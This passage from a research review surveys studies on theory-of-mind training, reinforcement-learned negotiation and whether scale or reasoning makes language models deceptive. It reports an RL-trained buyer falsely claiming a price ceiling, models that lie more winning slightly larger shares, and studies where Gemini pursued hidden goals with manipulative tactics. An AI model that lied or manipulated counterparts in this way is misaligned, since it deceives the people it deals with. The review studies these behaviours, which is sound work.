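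Zhong and colleagues tested the explanation directly by training on ExploreToM. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 94–96% on that dataset with every training method, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. The model had apparently learned rules that worked on ExploreToM but led to wrong answers on Hi-ToM.

### Training on cleaner questions

Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on datasets in which their audit had found no shortcuts. One was OpenToM, whose questions cover where characters think an object is and how they feel about what others did with it. Using only 2,800 training questions, they compared imitation (supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers) to reinforcement learning, with and without written reasoning.

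| Training | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 46.4 |
| Imitation of correct answers | 77.4 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 60.1 | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 83.0 | 89.1 |

With reinforcement learning, the 7B model did worse than with imitation when it had to answer immediately, but better when it could reason first. Written reasoning added 10.4 points under reinforcement learning. The 6-point lead over imitation is harder to explain, because the imitation method used no written reasoning. Zhong and colleagues did not test the fourth combination, imitation of good reasoning, saying that such examples are expensive to collect. Without that test, we can't tell whether the model needed the reward or only needed to learn to reason about such stories before answering.

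The trained model's reasoning itself contains useful information. Giving the untrained 7B model this reasoning, with the final answers removed, raised its score from 46.4% to 74.7%. That is about two-thirds of the full gain from training.

Training made far more difference than size. Going from 3B to 7B added about 6 points for models with no further training, models trained by imitation, and models trained by reinforcement learning with reasoning. Reinforcement learning with reasoning added 42.4 points to the smaller model and 42.7 to the larger one, so the two effects are nearly additive, with an interaction of 0.3 points by the formula given earlier. Without written reasoning, reinforcement learning helped the larger model 12.7 points more than the smaller one. Writing out the steps may matter most for a small model, which can do less of the reasoning internally.

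The comparison somewhat favors training over size, since the 7B model is only a little more than twice as large as the 3B model. If each tenfold increase in parameters added the same number of points, the scores of these two untrained models would imply a gain of about 16 points per increase, still much less than the gain from training.

Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (October 2026) studied a wider range of model sizes in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*. They trained five Qwen2.5 models and compared free-form reasoning with a stricter format, in which the model had to write a short if-then rule before answering, such as "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, then she will use it to make the latte." The table averages accuracy across their four tests.

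| Model size | No training (%) | Imitation of answers (%) | Reinforcement learning, free reasoning (%) | Reinforcement learning, if-then rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 36.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 58.2 |
| 1.5B | 29.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| 3B | 47.4 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| 7B | 52.0 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 81.0 |
| 14B | 62.2 | 77.4 | 78.9 | 85.3 |

A 1.5B model with the best training outperformed an untrained model more than nine times its size. But size still mattered after training. From 0.5B to 14B, accuracy rose by 26 points without training and 27 points with the if-then method, so the effects of size and training again roughly add up. Some of these gains may come from shortcuts, because the four tests include Hi-ToM and ToMi.

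Oh and colleagues found almost no advantage for free-form reinforcement learning over imitation (67.0% against 66.7% on average), whereas Zhong's 7B model gained 6 points. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Oh and colleagues used only the simpler questions about location from OpenToM. Zhong's advantage on such questions was also small, at about 2.5 points for the 7B model, but it was much larger on precise second-order locations (85% against 68%) and on characters' attitudes (76% against 65%). The free-form reasoning in Oh's experiment also averaged only 52 tokens, which leaves little room for a complicated argument.

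The if-then rules worked better than free reasoning and used about half as many tokens. Asking untrained models for such a rule added 6.9 points on average, so some of the benefit comes from the format. Fine-tuning the models to copy rules written by GPT-5 mini led to lower accuracy than training them to copy only the answers. The reward checked only that a rule contained an "if" and that the final answer was correct, not whether the rule was true. Rules from the larger models helped GPT-4o mini answer the same questions, while rules from the smallest models made it less accurate, so a small model's correct answer may come with a useless rule.

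### How far the training transfers

Models that have learned to reason about minds should also improve on tests they did not train on. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7B model on only first-order OpenToM questions, then tested it on second-order ones. It answered 74.3% correctly after reinforcement learning, compared with 65.3% after imitation and 45.7% with no training. Moving the stories from households to hospitals, museums and airports lowered the reinforcement learning model's score by about 1 point and the imitation model's by about 7.

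Another check changed a key word in a story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer flipped. On OpenToM, this change lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 17.1 points for the one trained by imitation. A model that had only memorised which words go with which answers should have lost more than 7.9 points.

Transfer to other datasets was weaker. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised the score on ToMATO from 67.5% to 70.4%, while imitation lowered it to 56.8%. Training on ToMATO itself had raised the score to 90.0%, so reinforcement learning on OpenToM produced only about an eighth of that gain. The score on ExploreToM rose from 62.0% to 71.0%, but that dataset has shortcuts, which makes the gain harder to interpret. Both datasets also differ from OpenToM in style and question format, so a model could understand the characters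 and still lose points.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) is more pessimistic. It also used reinforcement learning to train a small model on theory-of-mind datasets, but found that the training transferred poorly beyond them. Zhong and colleagues list it among the studies that relied on FANToM or Hi-ToM, so shortcuts in the training questions could be one reason for the poor transfer.

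There is less evidence on transfer between mathematics and theory of mind. Lu and colleagues found that training on theory-of-mind questions left scores on grade-school mathematics unchanged. This gives no sign of a general reasoning skill that improves both, but models can answer many such questions using shortcuts, and transfer from mathematics to theory of mind matters most here. A direct test would train one copy of a base model on mathematics and another on questions about minds, then give both copies theory-of-mind tests that are less prone to shortcuts.

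### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the reliance on shortcuts by grading the reasoning itself. They wrote 800 difficult questions, called ToMBench-Hard, and used 700 of them to train Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning. Their reward has roughly this form:

reward = format × (correct answer + order of steps + quality of steps) × length.

GPT-4o scored whether the reasoning moved in order from identifying the social cues to interpreting them, identifying the characters' goals and then choosing an answer. A separate reward model scored whether each step was correct. The other scores were multiplied by the length score, so even a correct answer received a low reward if the reasoning was repetitive or far too long.

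Across eight tests of social reasoning, the 8B model's average rose from 58.8% to 70.0% when the researchers rewarded only the format and the correct answer, and to about 73% with the full reward, which also graded the reasoning. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 66.2% without this training. Turning on thinking added only 1 to 3 points to the averages of the untrained 4B, 8B and 32B models. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on social questions, and a smaller part from grading the reasoning.

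The gains were uneven. The 8B model improved by almost 16 points on Hi-ToM and 11 on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, but by only 4 on a test about white lies and hardly at all on one about everyday social situations. Removing the length score lowered its Hi-ToM result from 70.8% to 62.7% and made its reasoning about three and a half times as long. This gives some independent support to Gong's claim that excessive reasoning hurts performance on Hi-ToM, although unfinished answers could have contributed here too.

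Human experts scored 89% on ToMBench-Hard, far above DeepSeek-R1 (61%), o3 (59%) and GPT-5 (56%). Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5, so the gap may have narrowed.

Some of the gap may also come from the questions. In one, Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums and historic districts. Isabella then invites Ethan on a trip, and the model must choose the destination. The official answer is a museum and heritage tour. DeepSeek-R1 was marked wrong for choosing a rainforest trek, which many readers would find more natural. GPT-5 scored 26% on the questions about intentions, about the same as random guessing among four options, although it scored 87% on the intention questions in the original ToMBench. A model trained on ToMBench-Hard may partly be learning the question writers' conventions, so its improvement on other tests is better evidence than its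 improvement on this one.

### Knowing what someone thinks and using it

In almost all of these tests, a model has to state what a character thinks. In a real interaction, it would also have to act on that knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a gap between these two abilities, comparing it to correctly predicting that an opponent will play rock and then playing scissors.

SimpleToM, one of the eight tests in Wu's study, measures part of this gap. Its questions cover what a character knows, what the character will do next, and whether an action was reasonable given that knowledge.

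| Model | What the character knows (%) | What the character will do (%) | Whether the action was reasonable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 52.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.9 | 68.2 | 64.5 |
| o3 | 99.0 | 80.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.1 | 73.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 94.4 | 57.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after Wu's full training | 98.8 | 92.0 | 99.5 |

The three large reasoning models were better than GPT-4o at working out what a character knew and would do, but worse at judging the character's actions. GPT-5's average over the three kinds of question rose from 73.6% to 99.2% when the researchers added the character's mental state to the prompt. The model could evidently use this information but often did not without help. This resembles the inconsistency that de Haan and colleagues found, except that reasoning training had not solved it in GPT-5.

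Wu's training seems to close the gap without any reminder. However, the jump from 33.7% to 99.5% on judgements is suspiciously large for a model that still got about half of the questions about white lies wrong. If most of the actions in SimpleToM are reasonable, a model that learned to judge characters leniently would score almost as well. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, which tested models only on questions and answers. A stronger test would put the model in the situation and give it something to gain from reading the other person correctly.

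## What makes a model a better negotiator?

Practice at bargaining has produced the largest improvements so far, especially in haggling over a single price. Larger models and models that think before they answer also score higher in most comparisons. In the most detailed experiment, however, their higher scores came mainly from closing more deals and staying within budget, not from getting better prices. There is some evidence that larger models gain more from practice, but the result depends heavily on how the practice is set up.

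### Haggling over one price

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from a seller played by another copy of the same model. They used 802 Amazon listings for training and kept 128 for testing. The buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost, and they have up to six rounds to agree on a price. In each round, the buyer writes hidden reasoning, a short message and a formal offer.

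If the two sides agree, the buyer's reward is

reward = (budget − price) / (budget − cost).

The reward is the buyer's share of the surplus. If talks fail, the reward is 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1.

One test product was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, which left a surplus of $32.76. Before training, the buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered its full $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was zero. After training, the buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, falsely claiming that it could go no higher. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was (56 − 30) / 32.76, or about 0.79.

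For some products, the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, so no price suits both. The formula then uses the absolute value of the bottom line, which makes the reward for any purchase negative, so the best choice is to walk away. During training, the average reward rose from 0.024 to 0.826 on products where a good deal was possible, and from −0.438 to nearly zero on the others.

### Four phases of learning

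The researchers used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, with eight attempts at each of 64 products per training step. They describe four phases over 60 steps.

In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to open low, and its offers above budget almost disappeared. Between steps 12 and 20, it opened so low that the sellers often refused to deal. The few deals it made were very profitable, but failed talks earned nothing, so the average reward stalled. From step 20 to step 30, the buyer opened a little higher and more talks succeeded. After step 30, its opening offers fell again, but about 90% of talks still ended in a deal.

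Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to increasingly sophisticated persuasion, but a buyer could also get the same results by learning when to concede or by learning this particular seller's habits. In the cologne example, the trained buyer's messages were only a sentence or two long, and the seller said in its first reply that it could not go below $30, which became the final price.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested the role of language more directly in simulated supply-chain bargaining. Removing the messages and leaving only numerical offers barely changed the average split between buyers and sellers, although it shifted the results of some OpenAI and Google models. The paper contrasts this with a study of open-ended negotiations between AIs, in which a warm tone affected the outcome. Running Liu's trained buyer without its messages would show how much of its success comes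 from persuasion.

The speed of the first phase suggests that the untrained model could already bargain harder but did not do so by default. The prompt told the buyer to spend as little as possible, not just to stay within budget, but this general instruction was not enough to make it bargain harder. A more specific instruction, such as to open at a fifth of the list price, might have achieved part of what training did. Liu and colleagues compared their buyer only with other language models, so it is unclear how well a simple script with a low opening offer would have done.

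### What size, thinking and practice each improve

Liu and colleagues ran the same test on many other buyers against the untrained 30B seller. Each buyer negotiated four times for each of the 128 products.

| Buyer | Reward | Talks ending in a deal (%) | Share of surplus in completed deals (%) | Offers above budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | −0.113 | 51.6 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.013 | 73.4 | 23.9 | 10.4 |
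| Qwen3 235B | 0.112 | 79.3 | 16.8 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0.261 | 85.9 | 32.9 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0.324 | 91.8 | 32.7 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, thinking off | 0.286 | 78.1 | 40.3 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, thinking on | 0.234 | 77.5 | 34.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking off | 0.354 | 84.4 | 42.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking on | 0.402 | 91.8 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 30B after targeted training | 0.766 | 92.0 | 83.9 | 0.1 |

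Within the Qwen3 series, reward rises steadily with model size. But the 235B model got a smaller share of the surplus than the 30B model when it made a deal. It scored higher overall because it closed more deals and rarely went over budget.

These sizes are also a poor guide to pretraining compute. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B model, so it would have taken less compute to pretrain on the same amount of text. Alibaba's post-training matters too. An earlier release of the 30B model, with thinking off, scored −0.218, while the July 2025 release in the table scored 0.013. That 0.23 difference is more than twice the gain from moving to the 235B model.

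Liu and colleagues tested five models with and without thinking, and four earned a higher reward with it. GPT-5.4's gain of 0.048 and gpt-oss-120b's loss of 0.052 could both be due to chance, given the reported standard errors. The weakest models showed the clearest gains. The reward rose from −0.063 to 0.117 for gpt-oss-20b and from −0.218 to −0.007 for the earlier Qwen3 30B, largely because both went over budget much less often. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 closed more deals with thinking on, but their share of the surplus in those deals hardly changed. Thinking seems to help a model follow the rules and reach an agreement more than it helps the model get a good price.

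Targeted training had a far larger effect than either. It raised the 30B model's reward by 0.75, about seven and a half times the gain from moving to the 235B model, and it more than tripled the model's share of the surplus in completed deals.

### Other sellers

That comparison favours the trained buyer because, unlike the other models, it had been trained on the reward Liu and colleagues used for scoring and against the same seller. A fairer test used GPT-5.4 as the seller, which the buyer had not faced in training. The trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, still more than twice the 0.182 that GPT-5.4 scored as a buyer against the same seller.

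The untrained 30B model scored −0.274 against GPT-5.4, so training still raised the score by 0.68 points. Almost half of that gain came from avoiding the basic mistake of going over budget. The untrained buyer did this in 32.4% of these negotiations and lost one point each time, while the trained buyer never did it.

The trained buyer also bargained harder and lost more deals as a result. It closed 75% of its negotiations with GPT-5.4, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 as a buyer. Dividing the average reward by the share of negotiations that succeeded gives about 0.54 per completed deal for the trained buyer and 0.20 for GPT-5.4. The reward doesn't penalize failed negotiations, but someone who urgently needs the product might prefer the buyer that closes more deals.

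The researchers also instructed the original seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. Against the begging seller, the trained buyer scored 0.695 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.380. Against the insulting seller, the trained buyer scored 0.499. The paper gives two different figures for GPT-5.4 here, 0.126 and 0.227, both far lower. Against the seller that refused almost every offer, the trained buyer scored 0.117 and GPT-5.4 scored close to zero.

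### Contracts with many terms

Most business negotiations cover more than a price. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) studied contracts with 7 to 10 terms. A used-car sale, for example, might cover the price, the interior, a service plan and accessories. On some terms, a gain for one side is a loss for the other. On others, the two sides prefer different options and care to different degrees. Both can benefit if each gives way on the terms that matter less to it, but neither sees the other's priorities.

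This kind of trade requires negotiators to use what they know about the other side. Tabacof and Joglekar cite earlier work in which language models judged the other party's preferences accurately but failed to use that knowledge to make useful trades. Models had the same problem in the theory-of-mind tests, where they could identify what a character knew but did not apply it.

The researchers used GRPO to train four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers. Each negotiation scores from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, or −0.3 if it fails. The sellers trained with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers and were tested with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Each version of each seller negotiated the same scenarios, 64 in each of nine business areas, with both test buyers, which makes 1,152 negotiations per version.

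They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The table compares a standard rate after 104 training steps with triple that rate after 56 steps.

| Model size | No training | Standard rate | Gain | Tripled rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | +0.001 | 0.460 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | +0.023 | 0.518 | +0.089 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | +0.063 | 0.601 | +0.076 |
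| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | +0.078 | 0.623 | +0.080 |

Here, size matters about as much as training. Among untrained models, going from 2.3B to 31B adds 0.120 points, while the largest gain from training is 0.089. After training at the better rate, the 2.3B model scores 0.460, well below the untrained 12B model's 0.525. The trained 4.5B model scores 0.518, roughly matching the untrained 12B model.

In an exploratory comparison, Tabacof and Joglekar also ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra as sellers. The models scored 0.515 and 0.504, no better than the untrained 12B model, although both are much more capable in general. The settings were not identical, and each commercial model faced a copy of itself in half of its negotiations. Even so, general capability seems to be a poor predictor of how well a model sells.

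### Do larger models gain more from training?

At the standard rate, the answer seems to be yes. The 31B model gained 0.078 and the 2.3B model 0.001, so the interaction, by the earlier formula, is 0.077. This would fit the chess experiments, in which models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning, and results in mathematics, where larger models also learn more efficiently.

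At the tripled rate, the interaction between the smallest and largest models falls to 0.043. Between the 4.5B and 31B models, it falls from 0.055 to −0.009, which means that the 4.5B model gained slightly more. The three larger models each gained between 0.076 and 0.089, and the 2.3B model gained less.

According to the training logs, the 2.3B model's output probabilities changed much less than the 31B model's at the standard rate. The 2.3B model's lack of progress was therefore due at least partly to training that was too gentle, not an inability to learn. In the theory-of-mind experiments, the same interaction was close to zero for reinforcement learning with written reasoning.

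Raising the rate further, to ten times the standard, increased the 2.3B model's score to 0.473. But the model gained 0.112 points against GPT-5.6-Terra and nothing against Claude Sonnet 5. It had practised only against GPT models and had apparently learned to exploit something they share. Its writing also deteriorated, with fragments of code in 92% of its messages and "I appreciate" at the start of more than half its turns. Averaging scores over several opponents can hide this kind of failure, and so can testing against a single opponent from the family used in training.

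Several other factors could explain why the gain rises with size at the standard rate. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once at each rate, so they could not measure variation between runs. At the standard rate, the 31B model's score moved by 0.056 between two checkpoints, which is most of its total gain. The two smaller models also have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and about half of the rise in the gain occurs where the architecture changes. Finally, the same number of steps takes more computation for a larger model, and training the 31B model took 6 to 13 times as much as training the 2.3B model.

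The pattern also did not hold up well in the used-car sales, which the researchers had left out of training. Only two of the eight gains there were clearly above zero, and one came from the 2.3B model at the tripled rate. With 128 negotiations per seller, this part of the test was too small to detect gains of the usual size.

### Why practice helped so much more with a single price

Targeted training had a much larger effect than model size in Liu's experiment but only matched it in Tabacof and Joglekar's. The two studies' scores are not comparable, because zero means getting none of the surplus in one and getting the worst possible contract in the other. But the gains from training still differ when measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score. Training closed 76% of that distance for Liu's buyer and at most about 18% for Tabacof and Joglekar's Gemma sellers.

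The mistakes that the models made before training probably explain much of the difference in their gains. Liu's buyer opened near its budget, sometimes exceeded it, and failed to reach a deal in more than a quarter of its negotiations. A few thousand training attempts corrected most of these mistakes. The 12B and 31B Gemma sellers already closed every deal before training, and their task had no budget to exceed. However, a low starting score does not guarantee a large gain, since the 2.3B Gemma model started lowest and improved least.

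The tasks also differ in how much a simple habit can achieve. When only the price is at stake, a buyer can do very well by opening low and conceding slowly. With ten terms and hidden priorities, a seller has to discover which concessions the other side can make with little loss, and no single opening offer can reveal that. The Gemma sellers improved mostly in the simpler part of the task. For the 12B and 31B models, 75% to 81% of the gain came from terms on which one side's gain is the other's loss. At the standard rate, almost all of the seller's gain was the buyer's loss, but at the tripled rate the two sides' combined score also rose.

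The opponents also explain some of the gap. Liu's buyer trained against an untrained copy of itself, a weak bargainer, while the Gemma sellers faced leading commercial models from the start. The buyer's reward nearly halved against GPT-5.4, but its advantage over the untrained model shrank only from 0.75 to 0.68, so the weak opponent cannot be the main reason for the large gain.

Liu and colleagues also trained their model much harder. Their buyer practised in about 31,000 negotiations, compared with about 13,000 for the Gemma sellers at the standard learning rate and 7,000 at the tripled rate. The buyer's learning rate was 10 to 30 times as high, though learning rates are only roughly comparable between training systems. Unlike Tabacof and Joglekar, Liu and colleagues did not penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Tripling the learning rate had a large effect on some Gemma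 models, so stronger training might have closed part of the gap.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning matters far more than the number of parameters. They reach a similar conclusion in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), where they train a seller that faces several buyers at once. In one example, the untrained seller had a cost of $18.75 and immediately accepted an offer of $19.00, without approaching another buyer who would have paid up to $40.11.

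Tabacof and Joglekar object that the multi-buyer study compares one trained model with larger untrained ones. The same objection applies to the single-buyer experiment. These comparisons show that training can make up for smaller size, but they don't show how much a larger model would gain from the same training. Training the 4B and 235B Qwen3 models with Liu's method would answer that question.

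### When reinforcement learning undid an earlier gain

Reinforcement learning does not always produce a tougher bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 using GRPO, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller.

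Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in completed deals but usually led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. When the 8B model was the buyer facing GPT-4.1, its share rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning. As a seller, the 14B model closed 97.3% of possible deals before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning.

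Whether imitation training helped depends on how many deals the seller lost as a result. The 8B seller's share of the surplus against GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5% to 60.6%, while its deal rate fell by only 9.8 percentage points, so it earned much more overall. The 14B seller probably earned less overall. Its share before training was 39.4%, or about 38% when failed talks count as zero. Even with a 68% share, the highest that Bergemann and colleagues report for imitation-trained sellers in any price range, closing only half of its deals would leave it with about 34%.

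Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which favoured closing deals. Walking away earned nothing for the outcome, while accepting poor terms earned at least a little. A deal that lost money also earned nothing for the outcome, so the reward did not distinguish it from sensibly walking away. When no good deal was possible, the 8B seller still agreed to a deal in 0.25% of talks with o3-mini after imitation learning, but in 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. The larger model may be more robust, but the researchers warn that two sizes are too few to tell.

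This explanation is incomplete, because Liu's reward also gave zero for walking away and Tabacof and Joglekar's penalised it, yet in both studies the models generally learned to get better terms. Part of the difference is probably that up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points in Bergemann's reward came from using the software correctly and making consistent offers, which left at most one point for the surplus. Liu's penalty for going over budget would also have discouraged the worst deals. The three studies suggest that the details of the reward can matter as much as the decision to use reinforcement learning.

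### How the best commercial models bargain

Bergemann and colleagues also held a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five commercial models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, came first in both roles, taking 47.2% of the surplus as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller. It also closed the most deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in both roles. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are not dedicated reasoning models, were well behind, taking 34.1% and 35.1% as buyers.

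This is more favourable to reasoning models than Liu's results, where turning on thinking barely improved prices. Reasoning RL may have changed how o3 bargains in ways that can't be seen by turning thinking on and off. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also think before it answers, was the worst buyer, with 24.3%. The five models differ in too many ways to show whether reasoning RL improves bargaining. The tournament also offers little support for the researchers' remark that negotiation skill is not an inherent property of scale, because of these differences and because the companies do not publish the sizes of most of these models.

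The tournament is more informative about tactics. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded quickly enough to close the deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the worst prices and the fewest deals. Some trained models also made ambitious opening offers. Liu's buyer learned to open low, and the 31B Gemma seller went from proposing terms in its first message 26% of the time to doing so almost always. But a model can improve without an ambitious opening. The 4.5B Gemma seller gained the most at the tripled rate, although it proposed terms in its first message only 21% of the time.

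### Bargaining with people, and on their behalf

In all of these training experiments, the other party was also a language model, and people may respond differently to a very low offer or a false claim about a budget. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of negotiation research, describes a study in which groups of people and groups of language models created about the same total surplus. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people demanded more and were refused more often. A model this cautious could do well with other models but still concede too much to a person.

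The best evidence from negotiations with people comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5 bargained with business students at the end of a negotiation course. In a property sale negotiated over price alone, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus across 68 negotiations. In a job negotiation with several terms, it took 46.2% across 40 negotiations, which is not significantly different from an even split. The students had just received extra coaching on that type of negotiation.

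GPT-5 was always the buyer in the property sale, so part of its advantage could come from the role. The job negotiation is a cleaner comparison because the researchers assigned roles at random, but its sample is too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either side. If the difference between the two tasks is real, it matches the training experiments, where models improved most at claiming a larger share of a fixed amount.

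Zhu and colleagues used the same model throughout these negotiations with people, but they compared models in another job negotiation, where two copies of a model tried to create as much joint value as possible. Pairs of students achieved 87% of the maximum, compared with 96% for GPT-5, 81% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for Claude Opus 4.5. They then added software that had the models track the other side's preferences and plan each round before replying. This raised GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 90%, but GPT-5 only to 97%. Writing out a plan may therefore help most when a model would not otherwise do so, as thinking mode helped the weakest of Liu's buyers.

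Reasoning may also help with the arithmetic of comparing contracts. In Zhu's tests, GPT-5 calculated the value of deals correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for GPT-4.1. xAI's models show a similar jump, from 15.3% for Grok-3 to 93.5% for Grok 4. However, accurate arithmetic is not essential for a good result. With the planning software, Grok-3 achieved 96% of the maximum joint value, about the same as GPT-5.

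Models that lied more than their opponents also tended to get a slightly larger share, by about 2 percentage points for a typical difference in lie rates. The models lied more when negotiating only over price, perhaps because claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested models that bargained for real people over real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees described what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then negotiated for them without further instructions. The company ran the market four times, and in two runs it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

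Opus, the stronger model, got better results than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. By contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

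Opus and Haiku differ in more than size, so the experiment cannot show which part of their training caused the gap between them. Participants did not seem to notice the gap. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other preferred their results with Haiku.

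## Does scale or reasoning training make models better at deceiving?

No published experiment appears to have shown that pretraining scale or reasoning RL, by itself, makes a model better at fooling people. Training on human approval has the clearest effect, having made models' wrong answers more convincing in a controlled experiment. Reasoning models misstate their intentions more often in competitive games, but this doesn't show that they are more skilled at deceiving.

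A model that deceives more readily is not necessarily more skilled at it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the Google DeepMind manipulation studies mentioned earlier, in which people talked with Gemini 3 Pro. The model always had a hidden goal. In some conversations it also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, while in others it had instructions not to deceive. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so counting a model's lies is not enough to determine whether people believed them.

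### Deliberation and moral advice

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which honesty carries a penalty. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate produced. You can correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000, or accept the praise and say nothing. The researchers wrote some of the dilemmas and adapted others from an existing collection by adding similar penalties.

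The model had to pick option A or option B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter, either immediately or after it had deliberated, usually for a set 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. They tested six open models: three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), two of Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Olmo 3 7B. When the models answered immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Deliberation made the honest choice more likely in all three families, and longer deliberation generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned first, but its thinking level (low, medium or high) made almost no difference.

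This experiment isolates the effect of written reasoning, not of reasoning RL. The six main models were not specifically trained to write out their reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 that were, but again compared each model's immediate answers with its own answers after reasoning.

Some of the gain in honesty comes from correcting the models' tendency to favour whichever option came last. Reasoning increased honesty most when the deceptive option came last, but honesty also rose in nearly every case when the deceptive option came first.

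### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes models more honest partly because deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled a new answer or added random noise to the model's internal activations, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones far more often than the reverse. They propose that writing out any deliberation moves the model through many internal states, and that it tends to end up in the more stable, honest ones.

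A higher flip rate for deceptive answers is weak evidence that a model has a special tendency to abandon deception, because honest answers were much more common to begin with. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 dilemmas honestly and 20 deceptively. If sampling again switches 10 answers in each direction, the overall split is unchanged, but half of the deceptive answers have flipped, compared with an eighth of the honest ones.

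Another of their tests uses equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, which avoids this problem. The researchers took two deliberations that had led to the same answer, blended the model's internal states from one to the other in small steps, and checked whether the answer's probability stayed above 50% throughout. For Gemma 3 12B, it stayed above 50% for all 192 honest pairs but only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. For Qwen3 4B, all honest and deceptive pairs passed. With the heaviest added noise, 172 honest and 164 deceptive pairs passed, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Deceptive answers may therefore be less stable in some models than in others.

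The researchers also argue that the content of the reasoning cannot fully explain its effect. They had Gemini 3 Flash read deliberations by Gemma 3 27B, cut off before the decision, and predict the choice. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the deliberation ended in honesty but only 53% when it ended in deception, which they describe as no better than chance. But the sample contained equal numbers of each, so Gemini was right about 75% of the time overall. It was also right about 95% of the time when it predicted deception, so the deliberations evidently contained a good deal of information about the final choice.

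### Games in which lying pays

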